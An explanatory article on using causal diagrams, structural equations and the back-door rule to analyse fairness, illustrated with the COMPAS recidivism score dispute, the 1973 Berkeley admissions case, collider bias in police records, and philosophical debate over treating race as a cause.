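# Causal diagrams for fairness analysis: confounders, mediators and the COMPAS recidivism score

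## The COMPAS dispute and the language of causal diagrams

A causal diagram represents the variables in a data set as points and their possible influences on one another as arrows. Fairness researchers draw these diagrams to work out why two groups fare differently under a rule or test. The same raw gap between black and white defendants could arise because race directly affects the result, because race affects other things that in turn affect the result, or because something correlated with race but not caused by it affects the result.

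Much of this research uses the example of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that rates how likely a person is to offend again. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the tool wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. They also released their data, from Broward County, Florida. A reanalysis of those data, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), credits the investigation with helping to drive research on algorithmic fairness.

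### The tool and its use in Broward County

COMPAS is the product of Northpointe, a company founded in 1989 by Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, a corrections official. According to ProPublica, they sold the company to Constellation Software, a Toronto conglomerate, in 2011. Northpointe has traded as equivant since 2017.

Defendants answer some of the assessment's 137 questions, and the answers to the rest come from criminal records. The questions cover subjects such as whether a parent ever went to jail and how often the defendant got into fights at school, but not race. A January 2018 paper described the tool as putting all 137 answers into one formula. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant rejected this description, saying that most of the items measure needs, which guide treatment and support, and play no part in the risk score. Severson (2026) explains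 in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft report for a New Mexico jail, that the company has published which variables enter each risk scale but not their weights.

Each COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, though jurisdictions can change the cut-offs. The score ranks a defendant against a reference population, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of reoffending. Defendants in Broward received at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. "The COMPAS score" below means the recidivism score.

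In 2008 the Broward County sheriff's office, short of jail space, began using COMPAS scores to help identify defendants who could safely be released on bail before trial. The county did not use the scores in sentencing, and technical papers sometimes wrongly describe them as an aid to parole decisions. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the journalists obtained scores for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, discarding scores from parole, probation and other later stages. The judges who ruled on release saw the scores but did not have to follow them, so a racial gap in scores does not by itself show a racial gap in detention. John Hurley, who oversaw most of the hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS "in a couple years".

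COMPAS remains in use. According to Severson, hundreds of American jurisdictions use it, and the New Mexico jail in that report uses it to assign inmates to custody levels. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) counts 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025, which staff used to set levels of supervision and plan treatment. The Judicial Council of California's *Master Agreement MA-202002 Amendment Number 2* (2025) extends a contract with COMPAS's maker, "Northpointe Inc. d/b/a equivant", to October 2028, but the contract covers pretrial and case-management software, not COMPAS. OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025), a survey by the Florida legislature's research office, found that 22 of 33 pretrial programmes used a risk assessment tool in 2024. COMPAS is not among the nine tools it lists, but that is not enough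 to conclude that Broward has dropped it.

### The dispute in numbers

ProPublica matched the scores to court and jail records by name and date of birth. It counted a person as a recidivist if the records showed a new arrest within two years, so it used arrest as a proxy for offending. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. In a random sample of 400 cases, the journalists found matching errors in 3.75 percent.

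They then treated any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score.

ProPublica calculated its error rates for COMPAS from 7,214 people with at least two years of records. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data for about 5,000 of these defendants and got slightly different figures. Writers on COMPAS quote both sets, so it helps to compare them.

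| | Black (7,214 sample) | White (7,214 sample) | Black (5,000 sample) | White (5,000 sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded recidivism | 51% | 39% | 52% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% | 58% | 33% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% | 42% | 22% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% | – | – |

The pattern does not depend on the choice of cutoff. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as a prediction of reoffending, black defendants with no new arrest were about three times as likely as their white counterparts to score in that range.

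Northpointe replied that the score is calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their race. The data largely support this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that 60 percent of white and 61 percent of black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, and the rates were about as close at the other nine scores. The rates differ more when the scores are combined into two broad groups. In ProPublica's counts, 63 percent of black and 59 percent of white defendants rated medium or high reoffended, as did 35 percent of black and 29 percent of white defendants rated low.

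Both sides had their numbers right. Calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold when the groups have different base rates, or overall rates of reoffending. In an invented example, 60 percent of the people rated higher risk and 30 percent of those rated low reoffend in both groups. If the first group has a base rate of 51 percent, 70 of every 100 members must have the higher rating, because 60 percent of 70 plus 30 percent of 30 is 51. If the second has a base rate of 39 percent, only 30 of every 100 can have it. Of the 49 people per 100 in the first group who do not reoffend, 28 have the higher rating, or 57 percent. In the second group, 12 of the 61 who do not reoffend have it, or 20 percent.

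The general rule follows from counting the same people in two ways. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of its higher-risk members who reoffend, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but differ in p, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or never flags a reoffender.

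This shows that a calibrated score had to produce some imbalance in Broward, but not that the base rates or the scores are as they should be. In its reply to the company, ProPublica agreed that about 60 percent of higher-risk defendants in both groups went on to reoffend, but stood by its point about who bears the errors. Corbett-Davies and colleagues thought it hard to call a rule equitable if the same score meant different things for different races. They did not think this was a reason to dismiss ProPublica's finding, and suggested that counties might replace money bail with something less harmful to people wrongly flagged, such as electronic monitoring.

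ProPublica also ran a regression on 6,172 defendants, holding constant age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and later recidivism. Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. Angwin and colleagues described this as a test that "isolated the effect of race". That is a causal claim, and a regression table alone cannot support it. If race influences how many prior offences a person has on record, holding prior offences constant removes part of race's effect on the score. Whether that part should be removed depends on what one wants to know and on how the variables affect one another.

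### Nodes, arrows and paths

Take three variables: race (X), prior record (W) and COMPAS score (Ŷ, read "Y-hat"). Write x0 for the white group and x1 for the black group. In a diagram each variable is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first may influence the second by some route that passes through no other node in the drawing. The example has three arrows:

- race → prior record
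- prior record → score
- race → score

No arrow leads from the score back to the record, because the record came first. In general, these diagrams contain no loops, so following the arrows forward from a node never leads back to it.

A path is any chain of nodes joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. Influence travels along paths whose arrows all point forward. Two such paths lead from race to score, one direct and one through the prior record.

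The arrow from race to score can be correct even though COMPAS has no question about race, because an arrow is direct only relative to the other variables in the diagram. Race may affect a person's schooling or chances of work, and these may affect the score. Until somebody adds schooling and work as nodes, the arrow from race to score includes any effect that passes through them. The arrow therefore does not imply that the software looks up a defendant's race.

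An arrow in a causal diagram means only that a direct influence is possible, and the influence may be tiny or zero. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, that there is no direct influence at all. An analyst who erases the arrow from race to score, for example, is claiming that race affects the score only through the prior record. If that were true, and no hidden variables were involved, black and white defendants with the same record would have the same distribution of scores. The regression above is evidence against this, because a difference remained among people with equal numbers of prior offences. This is not conclusive, since a count of prior offences leaves out much of a record, and two people with three each may have very different histories.

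Something hidden may well be at work. Think of an addiction that appears nowhere in the data. It could lead to arrests, and so lengthen a person's record, and it could also affect the answers to the questionnaire, and so raise the score. Record and score would then rise and fall together for a reason other than the influence of one on the other. Analysts mark an unobserved shared cause of this kind with a dashed arrow that has a head at each end, here between prior record and score:

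prior record ⇠⇢ score

The rule about missing arrows matters most here. Leaving out a dashed arrow means assuming that two variables have no unmeasured common cause, and that assumption is rarely safe when the variables describe people's lives.

### Structural equations, interventions and counterfactuals

The drawing shows which variables may influence which, but not by how much. For that, each node needs a structural equation, a rule that gives its value in terms of the nodes with arrows into it and of a remainder, U, that covers everything unobserved:

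X := U_X

W := f_W(X, U_W)

Ŷ := f_Ŷ(X, W, U_Ŷ)

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation cannot be reversed as in ordinary algebra. The equations and the probabilities of the U terms together form a structural causal model. If the diagram has no dashed arrows, the U terms are independent of one another. A dashed arrow between record and score means that U_W and U_Ŷ may be dependent.

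An invented model with small whole numbers makes this easier to follow. Let X be 0 for a white and 1 for a black defendant, let W be the number of prior offences, and let both remainders average zero:

W := 1 + 2X + U_W

Ŷ := 2 + X + W + U_Ŷ

White defendants in this model average one prior offence and a score of 3, while Black defendants average three prior offences and a score of 6.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(W = 1) means replacing the equation for W, the prior record, with W := 1. This removes every arrow into W from the diagram. With everyone's record set to one offence, the mean scores are 3 and 4, so the gap shrinks from three points to one.

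This is different from selecting the defendants who have one prior offence. In this model, the two give the same answer if there are no hidden causes, but they can differ when the unrecorded addiction is included. People with short records are less often addicted, and their scores are lower partly for that reason. Selecting them therefore captures the effects of both the short record and the lower rate of addiction, while an intervention that shortened everybody's record would leave their addictions unchanged. Much of the theory of causal diagrams concerns when one can work out the result of an intervention from data in which nobody intervened.

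Counterfactuals go further, to a particular person. Take a black defendant with four prior offences and a score of 8. What would the score have been had this person been white? The calculation has three steps:

1. Work out the remainders from what is known about the person. Four offences is one more than the model's average for black defendants, so U_W = 1. The score equation gives 8 = 2 + 1 + 4 + U_Ŷ, so U_Ŷ = 1.
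2. Set X to 0 and leave the remainders alone, since they stand for everything else about the person.
3. Run the equations again. The record becomes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 offences, and the score becomes 2 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5.

If the person had been white but had the same four offences on record, the score would have been 2 + 0 + 4 + 1 = 7. So one point of the three-point difference between 8 and 5 remains when the record is held fixed, and the other two depend on the record changing along with race. Someone who thinks the record is a fair basis for a risk score may care only about the one point, while someone who thinks the record is itself a product of unequal treatment will want to count all three.

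These answers are only as accurate as the equations. Nobody observes the same defendant as both black and white, and a different set of equations with the same arrows and the same averages could give that defendant a different counterfactual score. Philosophers and statisticians also disagree about what it could mean to set somebody's race to another value.

What the diagram adds to the COMPAS dispute shows up if one changes the invented model slightly. Let race add three prior offences to the record instead of two, and nothing directly to the score:

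W := 1 + 3X + U_W

Ŷ := 2 + W + U_Ŷ

The distribution of scores in each group is exactly the same as before, with means of 3 and 6, but the entire gap now runs through the prior record. No one could tell the two models apart from race and score alone. The error rates and calibration figures that ProPublica and Northpointe cited against each other have the same limitation, because they are all calculated from race, score and re-arrest. They show that 58 percent of black defendants and 33 percent of white defendants were rated medium or high risk, and how often those ratings were wrong, but not which causal paths produced the 25-point gap.

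## Telling confounders, mediators and colliders apart

In the invented model above, holding the prior record constant shrank the racial gap in scores from three points to one, because it removed part of race's effect. Holding a different variable constant might instead remove a distortion or create one. The result depends on which way the arrows point between that variable, the protected attribute and the outcome.

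A confounder influences both the attribute and the outcome. A mediator has an arrow coming in from the attribute and one going out to the outcome. A collider has arrows coming in from two variables. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these roles with examples from medicine and education.

| Role | Arrows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | X ← Z → Y | Age affects both Alzheimer's disease and the risk of death |
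| Mediator | X → W → Y | Socioeconomic status affects diet, which affects heart disease |
| Collider | X → C ← Y | Childhood socioeconomic status and school grades both affect education at age 25 |

To classify a variable, an analyst can first ask whether it would have been different if the attribute had been different. If not, it cannot be a mediator, but it is a confounder if it is associated with the attribute and affects the outcome. If so, the variable is a mediator when it affects the outcome and a collider when the outcome affects it. Dates help distinguish these two cases, since nothing recorded after the outcome can have caused it. A variable can also be a collider because the attribute and a hidden cause of the outcome both affect it, and these colliders are easy to overlook.

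Taken strictly, the definition of a confounder leaves little room for race, because hardly anything in a person's life influences that person's race. Fairness researchers therefore use a wider one. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, require only that the attribute does not influence the confounder. Household income at birth is an example. A baby's race does not set the family's income, but the parents' race may have influenced the income and also influences the race of the child:

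child's race ← parents' race → income at birth → later arrests

The same measure can play different causal roles depending on when in a person's life it is taken. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* notes that socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder, but researchers usually measure it in adulthood, when race has had years to affect it. The article also cites Kaufman and Cooper's stricter view that race comes before every social or psychological status a study could measure, so all of them are effects of race in a racially stratified society.

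### Identical data from different diagrams

Schuler and colleagues warn that analysts generally cannot use statistical analysis to determine which role a variable has. The table below shows why, using invented data for 100 people in each of two racial groups.

| Group | Poor? | People | With a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | Yes | 60 | 30 |
| x1 | No | 40 | 4 |
| x0 | Yes | 20 | 10 |
| x0 | No | 80 | 8 |

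The new-arrest rate is 34 percent in group x1 and 18 percent in group x0, a gap of 16 points. In both groups, the rate is 50 percent among poor people and 10 percent among everyone else.

Suppose that "poor" means poor as an adult, and that race influenced who became poor. Race then adds 40 points to the poverty rate, poverty adds 40 points to the arrest rate, and the effect of race on arrest is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the whole gap. Now suppose that "poor" means born into a poor household, and that every count in the table stays the same. No chain of forward arrows then leads from a person's race to arrest, so the effect of race on arrest is zero.

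Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that if there are no hidden variables, two diagrams can fit exactly the same data when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders. Only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them count. The chain X → V → Y and the fork X ← V → Y meet these conditions. In both, X and Y are associated overall but not among people with the same value of V.

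The collider X → V ← Y produces the opposite pattern, in which X and Y are unrelated overall but become associated among people with the same V. This pattern helps identify a collider only when no arrow joins X and Y directly. A fairness analyst can rarely rule out that arrow, because whether race directly affects the outcome is often the question in dispute.

We cannot infer a variable's role from how the estimate changes when we add that variable to a regression. *Regression adjustment for causal inference* (Ho, 2025) shows why, using survey data on 3,013 people in England. People who met the World Health Organization's recommendation on physical activity had lower HbA1c, a blood marker for diabetes. The difference was 2.7 units before adjustment, 1.7 after a flexible adjustment for age, sex and education, and 1.5 after obesity was also added.

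If obesity makes people less active, it is a confounder and 1.5 is the better estimate. If inactivity makes people obese, obesity is a mediator and 1.5 understates the benefit of exercise. Ho found the same problem with long-term illness, which could be either a confounder or a collider. Adjusting for it brought the difference down to 1.4. Every model showed a benefit, so the choice mattered little. Where models disagree, Ho advises more caution, because the conclusion then depends on the roles assumed for the variables.

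### The back-door rule

Adjusting for a variable means comparing the groups at each of its values and then averaging the comparisons. Whether this helps depends on which paths it opens or closes. A path with no collider is open, so it can carry an association from one end to the other. Adjusting for any node along such a path closes it. A path with a collider is initially closed, and adjusting for the collider, or for something the collider influences, opens the path at that collider.

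A back-door path from X to Y is one that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. Any association it carries is not an effect of X. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, state the standard rule for dealing with these paths. A set of variables Z is enough to adjust for if

1. X influences none of the variables in Z, directly or indirectly, and
2. adjusting for Z closes every back-door path from X to Y.

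The effect of setting X to x then follows from ordinary data:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = 1 | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The sum runs over the values of Z. The formula weights the conditional rates by the mix of Z in the whole population, whereas a group's raw rate weights them by that group's own mix. In the table above, 80 of the 200 people are poor, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. If "poor" means poor at birth, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26 for both groups, and the gap correctly disappears.

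If "poor" means poor as an adult, the same sum gives 26 percent for both groups, even though race's effect on arrest is 16 points. The sum removes the whole effect because all of it runs through adult poverty. Condition 1 is meant to prevent this mistake. In this model, the zero difference between the groups is the effect race would have on arrest if everyone's adult poverty stayed fixed, which is narrower than the total effect of race on arrest.

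A variable that X does not influence can cause trouble too. Chiappa and Isaac give an example with these paths, relabelled here:

- X ← V → Y
- X ← V ← F → Y
- X ← E → V ← F → Y

V is a confounder, and adjusting for it closes the top two paths. But V is a collider on the bottom path, so the same adjustment opens that one. Adjusting for V together with either E or F closes all three. An analyst who has measured neither E nor F would get a biased answer whether or not they adjust for V. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024) discuss many such cases in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*. A "bad control" is a variable whose addition to a regression pulls the estimate away from the effect the analyst wants.

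### Department choice at Berkeley

The University of California, Berkeley, considered 12,763 applicants for graduate study in autumn 1973. It admitted 44 percent of the men and 35 percent of the women. In a 1975 paper in *Science*, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined whether these figures were evidence of bias against women.

Most later discussions use only the six largest departments, where the gap was wider. These departments admitted 45 percent of 2,691 men and 30 percent of 1,835 women, a gap of 14 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. The breakdown below is from *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a University of Pennsylvania teaching page based on a statistics textbook.

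| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with only 7 percent of the women. Growing up as a girl or a boy could well affect which subject a person applies to study, but choosing a department cannot change an applicant's sex, so the arrow runs from sex to department. Department also affects the chance of admission, so it is a mediator between sex and admission.

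If one applies the adjustment formula to department anyway, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, the gap reverses, with admission rates of 39 percent for men and 43 percent for women, according to the University of Pennsylvania page. These figures compare men and women as if both had applied to the same departments in the same proportions. Because department is a mediator, they do not measure the whole effect of sex on admission.

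Plečko and Bareinboim use a simplified version of the case to show how little the 14-point gap reveals by itself. Let X be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let D be 1 for a science department and 0 for arts and humanities. In both of their models, D is 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.2X, so 70 percent of men and 50 percent of women apply to science. The models differ in how the university decides:

- Department model: admission has probability 0.1 + 0.7D.
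- Direct model: admission has probability 0.1 + 0.14X.

In the department model, the university ignores sex and admits 80 percent of science applicants and 10 percent of the others. The admission rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59 for men and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for women. In the direct model, the university ignores department and admits 24 percent of men and 10 percent of women. The gap is 14 points in both models, but only in the direct model does the university treat men and women differently when they apply to the same department.

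The overall admission rates would be enough to tell this particular pair of models apart, since they are 59 and 45 percent in one and 24 and 10 percent in the other. But if admission in the direct model instead has probability 0.45 + 0.14X, the two models agree on every figure that involves only sex and admission, and only data on departments can distinguish them.

| Admission rate | Department model | Direct model, changed |
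|---|---|---|
| All men | 59% | 59% |
| All women | 45% | 45% |
| Men in science | 80% | 59% |
| Women in science | 80% | 45% |
| Men in arts and humanities | 10% | 59% |
| Women in arts and humanities | 10% | 45% |

The real figures look much more like the department model. Admission rates for men fall from over 60 percent in departments A and B to 6 percent in F, while the rates for men and women in the same department mostly differ by no more than five percentage points. The large exception is department A, which favoured women.

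### Colliders and arrest records

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom are offenders. Police arrest half of the offenders in each group. They also arrest 10 percent of the non-offenders in group A and 2 percent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Arrested non-offenders | 80 | 16 |
| Offenders as a share of those arrested | 56% | 86% |
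| Offenders as a share of those not arrested | 12% | 11% |

Offending does not depend on group at all here, but anyone who looked only at the arrested people would find a 30-point difference. Arrest is a collider:

group → arrest ← offending

An arrest is strong evidence of an offence in group B, where almost the only way to get arrested is to commit one, but weaker evidence in group A, where many people are arrested just for belonging to the group. Collecting data only on people who have been arrested has the same effect as including arrest in a regression, and ProPublica's data on Broward defendants are limited in this way.

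A mediator can be a collider as well. In the Berkeley case, suppose that an applicant's home state affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department then has arrows coming in from sex and from home state, and adjusting for it opens the path

sex → department ← home state → admission

Men and women who applied to the same department might then come from different states, and the comparison within departments would mix the effect of sex with the effect of home state. Bickel and another statistician, William Kruskal, debated this possibility. If the university had recorded home state, adjusting for it as well as department would close the path.

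Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, found the same structure in studies of police violence. Police records include the people officers stopped but not those they saw and let pass. Suppose officers stop white people only for serious crimes such as assault, but stop other people whatever they are doing. The white people in the records will then be more dangerous on average, and officers will use force on a larger share of them. Comparing only stopped people would suggest that officers are biased against white people, even though they are biased in their favor.

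Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York records from 2003 to 2013 to see how much this might matter. An analysis that assumed no racial bias in stops attributed 10 percent of the uses of force against black and Hispanic civilians to discrimination. Their corrected estimate was 39 percent.

The correction depends on Knox and colleagues' assumption that force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in those where they stop someone only because of race. *bias both ways*, a note on their article, shows that the direction of the error depends on this assumption. If race multiplies the chance of a stop by the same amount at every level of a hidden factor, such as how threatening a situation is, selecting on stops creates no association between race and that factor. If the multiplier is larger in more threatening situations, the error reverses, and a simple comparison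 can exaggerate discrimination in the use of force.

The arrest example follows the same rule. Membership of group A leaves an offender's risk of arrest unchanged but multiplies a non-offender's by five, which produces the 30-point difference. If police instead arrested 25 percent of group B's offenders and 5 percent of its non-offenders, membership of group A would double both risks. Group B's arrests would then include 50 offenders and 40 non-offenders, and offenders would make up 56 percent of those arrested in each group. If police arrested only 10 percent of group B's offenders and still 5 percent of its non-offenders, group B's share would drop to 33 percent and group A would look more criminal. An analyst who has only the arrest records cannot tell which of these cases applies.

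The role of arrest also depends on what the analyst means by the attribute. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) considers prosecutors who read a police report and decide whether to charge the person arrested. It defines the effect of race as the difference in charging rates that would result if the reports described arrested people at random as black or white. Under this definition, the attribute does not influence arrest, because the arrest happens before the prosecutor reads the report. But in real records, the descriptions are not random. If police arrested black people on weaker evidence, a fair comparison of charging rates has to adjust for the strength of the evidence.

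## What an arrow out of race can mean

In the study of charging decisions just described, race means the race given in a police report, which an experimenter could change. Most diagrams of the COMPAS data instead have a node for the defendant's own race, which nobody can change. The arrow from that node to prior record means that the record might differ if somebody set the defendant's race to another value, and it is hard to say what that would involve.

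The statistician Paul Holland raised the objection in a 1986 article known for the slogan "no causation without manipulation". Holland argued that a cause must be something that could be a treatment in an experiment. A drug qualifies because the same patient could take it or go without. He excluded race and sex because they are attributes, and for an attribute to change, the person must change and "no longer be the same unit" (quoted in Kohler-Hausmann 2019, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*). For Holland, "she did well on the exam because she is a woman" could mean only that women did better than men.

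Pearl and others reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can experiment on it. The moon causes the tides, for example, though nobody can move it. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees, but argues that too many different experiments could count as changing race. One could alter how a person looks, alter what other people believe about the person's race, or place the person in a society without racial disparities. Weinberger also discusses Alexandre Marcellesi's 2013 thought experiment, in which somebody changes a child's race by altering the genes of a fetus. Even if this made sense, it would not help a job applicant who wants to know whether an employer discriminated last week, because after a whole life lived as another race, the applicant might never have applied.

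The same choice arises with COMPAS. A change of race at birth could alter a person's schooling, contacts with the police and prior record, and might keep the person out of the Broward data. A change in the race that a judge perceives at a bail hearing would come too late to affect any of these. The arrow from race to prior record therefore requires the change at birth, but the change in perceived race is enough for an arrow from race to the judge's decision. A diagram with a single race node does not show which change is meant.

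Epidemiologists also disagree about whether race is a well-defined intervention, and many doubt that it is, according to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*. Estimating the effect of race seems more feasible when race stands for the experience of discrimination. For example, researchers can randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and compare how clinicians diagnose or treat them.

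### Perceived race and its signals

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that studies of discrimination should examine perceived race instead of race itself. The effect then begins when a decision-maker first perceives a person's race, so researchers can hold constant whatever happened earlier, such as the person's schooling.

This idea fits audit studies, in which researchers send decision-makers matched applications. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded black or white. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks. Because the names had to convey race, the researchers consulted birth records and ran a survey. They left out names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were more common among black people but which respondents did not associate with them.

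Perceptions of race can also vary without an experimenter. In 2006 Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers could not see a driver's race in the dark. A larger racial disparity by day would suggest that officers used race to decide whom to stop.

Weinberger thinks that perceived race cannot simply replace race in a diagram. Suppose race affects hiring both directly and through qualifications. The employer's perception may account for the direct path, but it cannot explain why an applicant lacks certain qualifications, since those came first. Weinberger therefore keeps race in the diagram and adds a signal:

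race → signal → decision

The researcher keeps the applicant's race the same but changes the signal from the value it would have if the applicant were black to the value it would have if the applicant were white. If every path from race to the decision passes through the signal, the resulting change in the decision is the whole effect of race on it. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

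For the COMPAS software, this reading gives a clear answer. Race is not an input, so entering the same answers and criminal record for a black and a white defendant would produce the same score. Perceived race has no effect on the formula itself. It can affect the information that goes into the formula, through officers who decide whom to stop, prosecutors who decide what to charge and interviewers who record a defendant's answers. One such route is:

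perceived race → arrests and charges → prior record → score

"Perceived race" here covers many perceptions by different people, some of them years before the assessment.

Plečko and Bareinboim adopt this reading in *COMPAS Analysis*, where they say their results concern the signals or perception of race. They find a direct effect of race on the score, one that does not pass through the offence counts and charge in their data. They conclude that Northpointe discriminated "purely based on race" and not on features related to race. This conclusion is stronger than their evidence, because the formula has no access to a defendant's race or appearance. Any direct effect they find must therefore reach the score through something they did not measure, such as other answers in the questionnaire.

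Signals are also harder to isolate in person than on a résumé. After the 2016 presidential debates in the United States, academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than to Clinton herself, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This does not show that Clinton's gender made no difference, because people may interpret the same smile differently in a man and a woman. The actor could smile less, but then the researchers would have to decide which other gestures to change. Weinberger accepts that if the list of changes becomes open-ended, the causal claim has no clear meaning. Signals may be similarly hard to isolate in a face-to-face COMPAS interview.

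### Components of race and equalised mediators

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of components such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Some of these can change, and a study can estimate the effect of changing one or more of them. Weinberger objects that this account does not explain what makes something a component of race, or why Bertrand and Mullainathan had to choose names that conveyed race to employers.

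On this reading, the COMPAS formula may respond to part of race, because some of the answers that enter the score could be components of race even though skin colour is not an input. An analyst with access to the formula could change one answer, recalculate the score and get a well-defined effect of that answer. To call it an effect of race, the analyst would still have to argue that, say, a history of unemployment is part of race.

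In 2014, the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson suggested a reading of the arrow that requires no intervention on race. They imagine giving both racial groups the same distribution of a mediator, such as adult socioeconomic status, and ask how much of the gap between the groups would remain. In the first invented model above, giving black defendants the same distribution of prior offences as white defendants would reduce the gap in COMPAS scores from three points to one.

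This reading suits questions about policy, but it requires specifying how the records become equal. The county could delete old entries, police could make fewer arrests for minor offences, or fewer people could offend. Any of these would lower a score that counts recorded offences, but they could affect later arrests very differently, since deleting an old entry does not change what the person has done. The gap that would remain if records were equal is therefore better defined for the COMPAS score than for recorded recidivism.

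VanderWeele and Robinson also describe a more demanding interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of physical appearance, parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation again raises the problem of how anyone could change all of these together.

### Race as a social category

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, rejects the counterfactual approach for a different reason from Holland's. She objects to the assumption that a black and a white version of a person could be identical in every other respect. Her objection is not to the practical obstacles, which researchers can get round, as audit studies show. The comedian Eddie Murphy also got round them in a 1984 television sketch, when he put on white make-up to see how New York treated a white man.

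The objection rests on social constructivism about race, the view that racial categories are products of history rather than biology. In the United States, these categories grew out of slavery, colonisation, segregation, and unequal access to housing and jobs, which made certain physical differences matter. People use skin colour and names to identify somebody's race, but race does not consist of them. Weinberger recounts Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which people called Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. An anthropologist who reported only that capes make people step aside would miss that they do so because of the Royals' rank.

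Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, turn this into an argument about modularity, the assumption that intervening on one part of a causal diagram leaves the other causal relations unchanged. Analysts rely on modularity to separate direct from indirect effects, because this requires changing race while holding the mediators fixed.

Modularity fails when one thing is part of what makes another thing what it is. Hydrogen is part of a water molecule, not a cause of it, and removing one hydrogen leaves a hydroxide ion, which has different properties. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to religion. A diagram might show being Catholic as a cause of both attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. They acknowledge that an individual Catholic can skip Mass. But if all Catholics attended Saturday services at a Jewish temple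 instead of Mass, being Catholic would mean something else, and there would be no reason to expect its other effects to stay the same.

They argue that sex and race work in this way too. The Berkeley diagram has an arrow from sex to department, but they regard the association of mathematics with men as part of what sex means in our society. If women and men applied to mathematics at equal rates, sex would have a different social meaning, and its effect on admissions might reveal little about discrimination in our society. They make the same objection to asking what effect race would have if black people's families and neighbourhoods had the same socioeconomic distribution as white people's.

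The argument also concerns why discrimination is wrong. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it differs from sex discrimination because earlobes do not affect anyone's standing in society. If society also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and certain careers, rejecting them would be wrong in a further way. So the patterns that analysts call indirect effects are part of what makes the direct effect objectionable. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little moral or metaphysical basis for separating the two.

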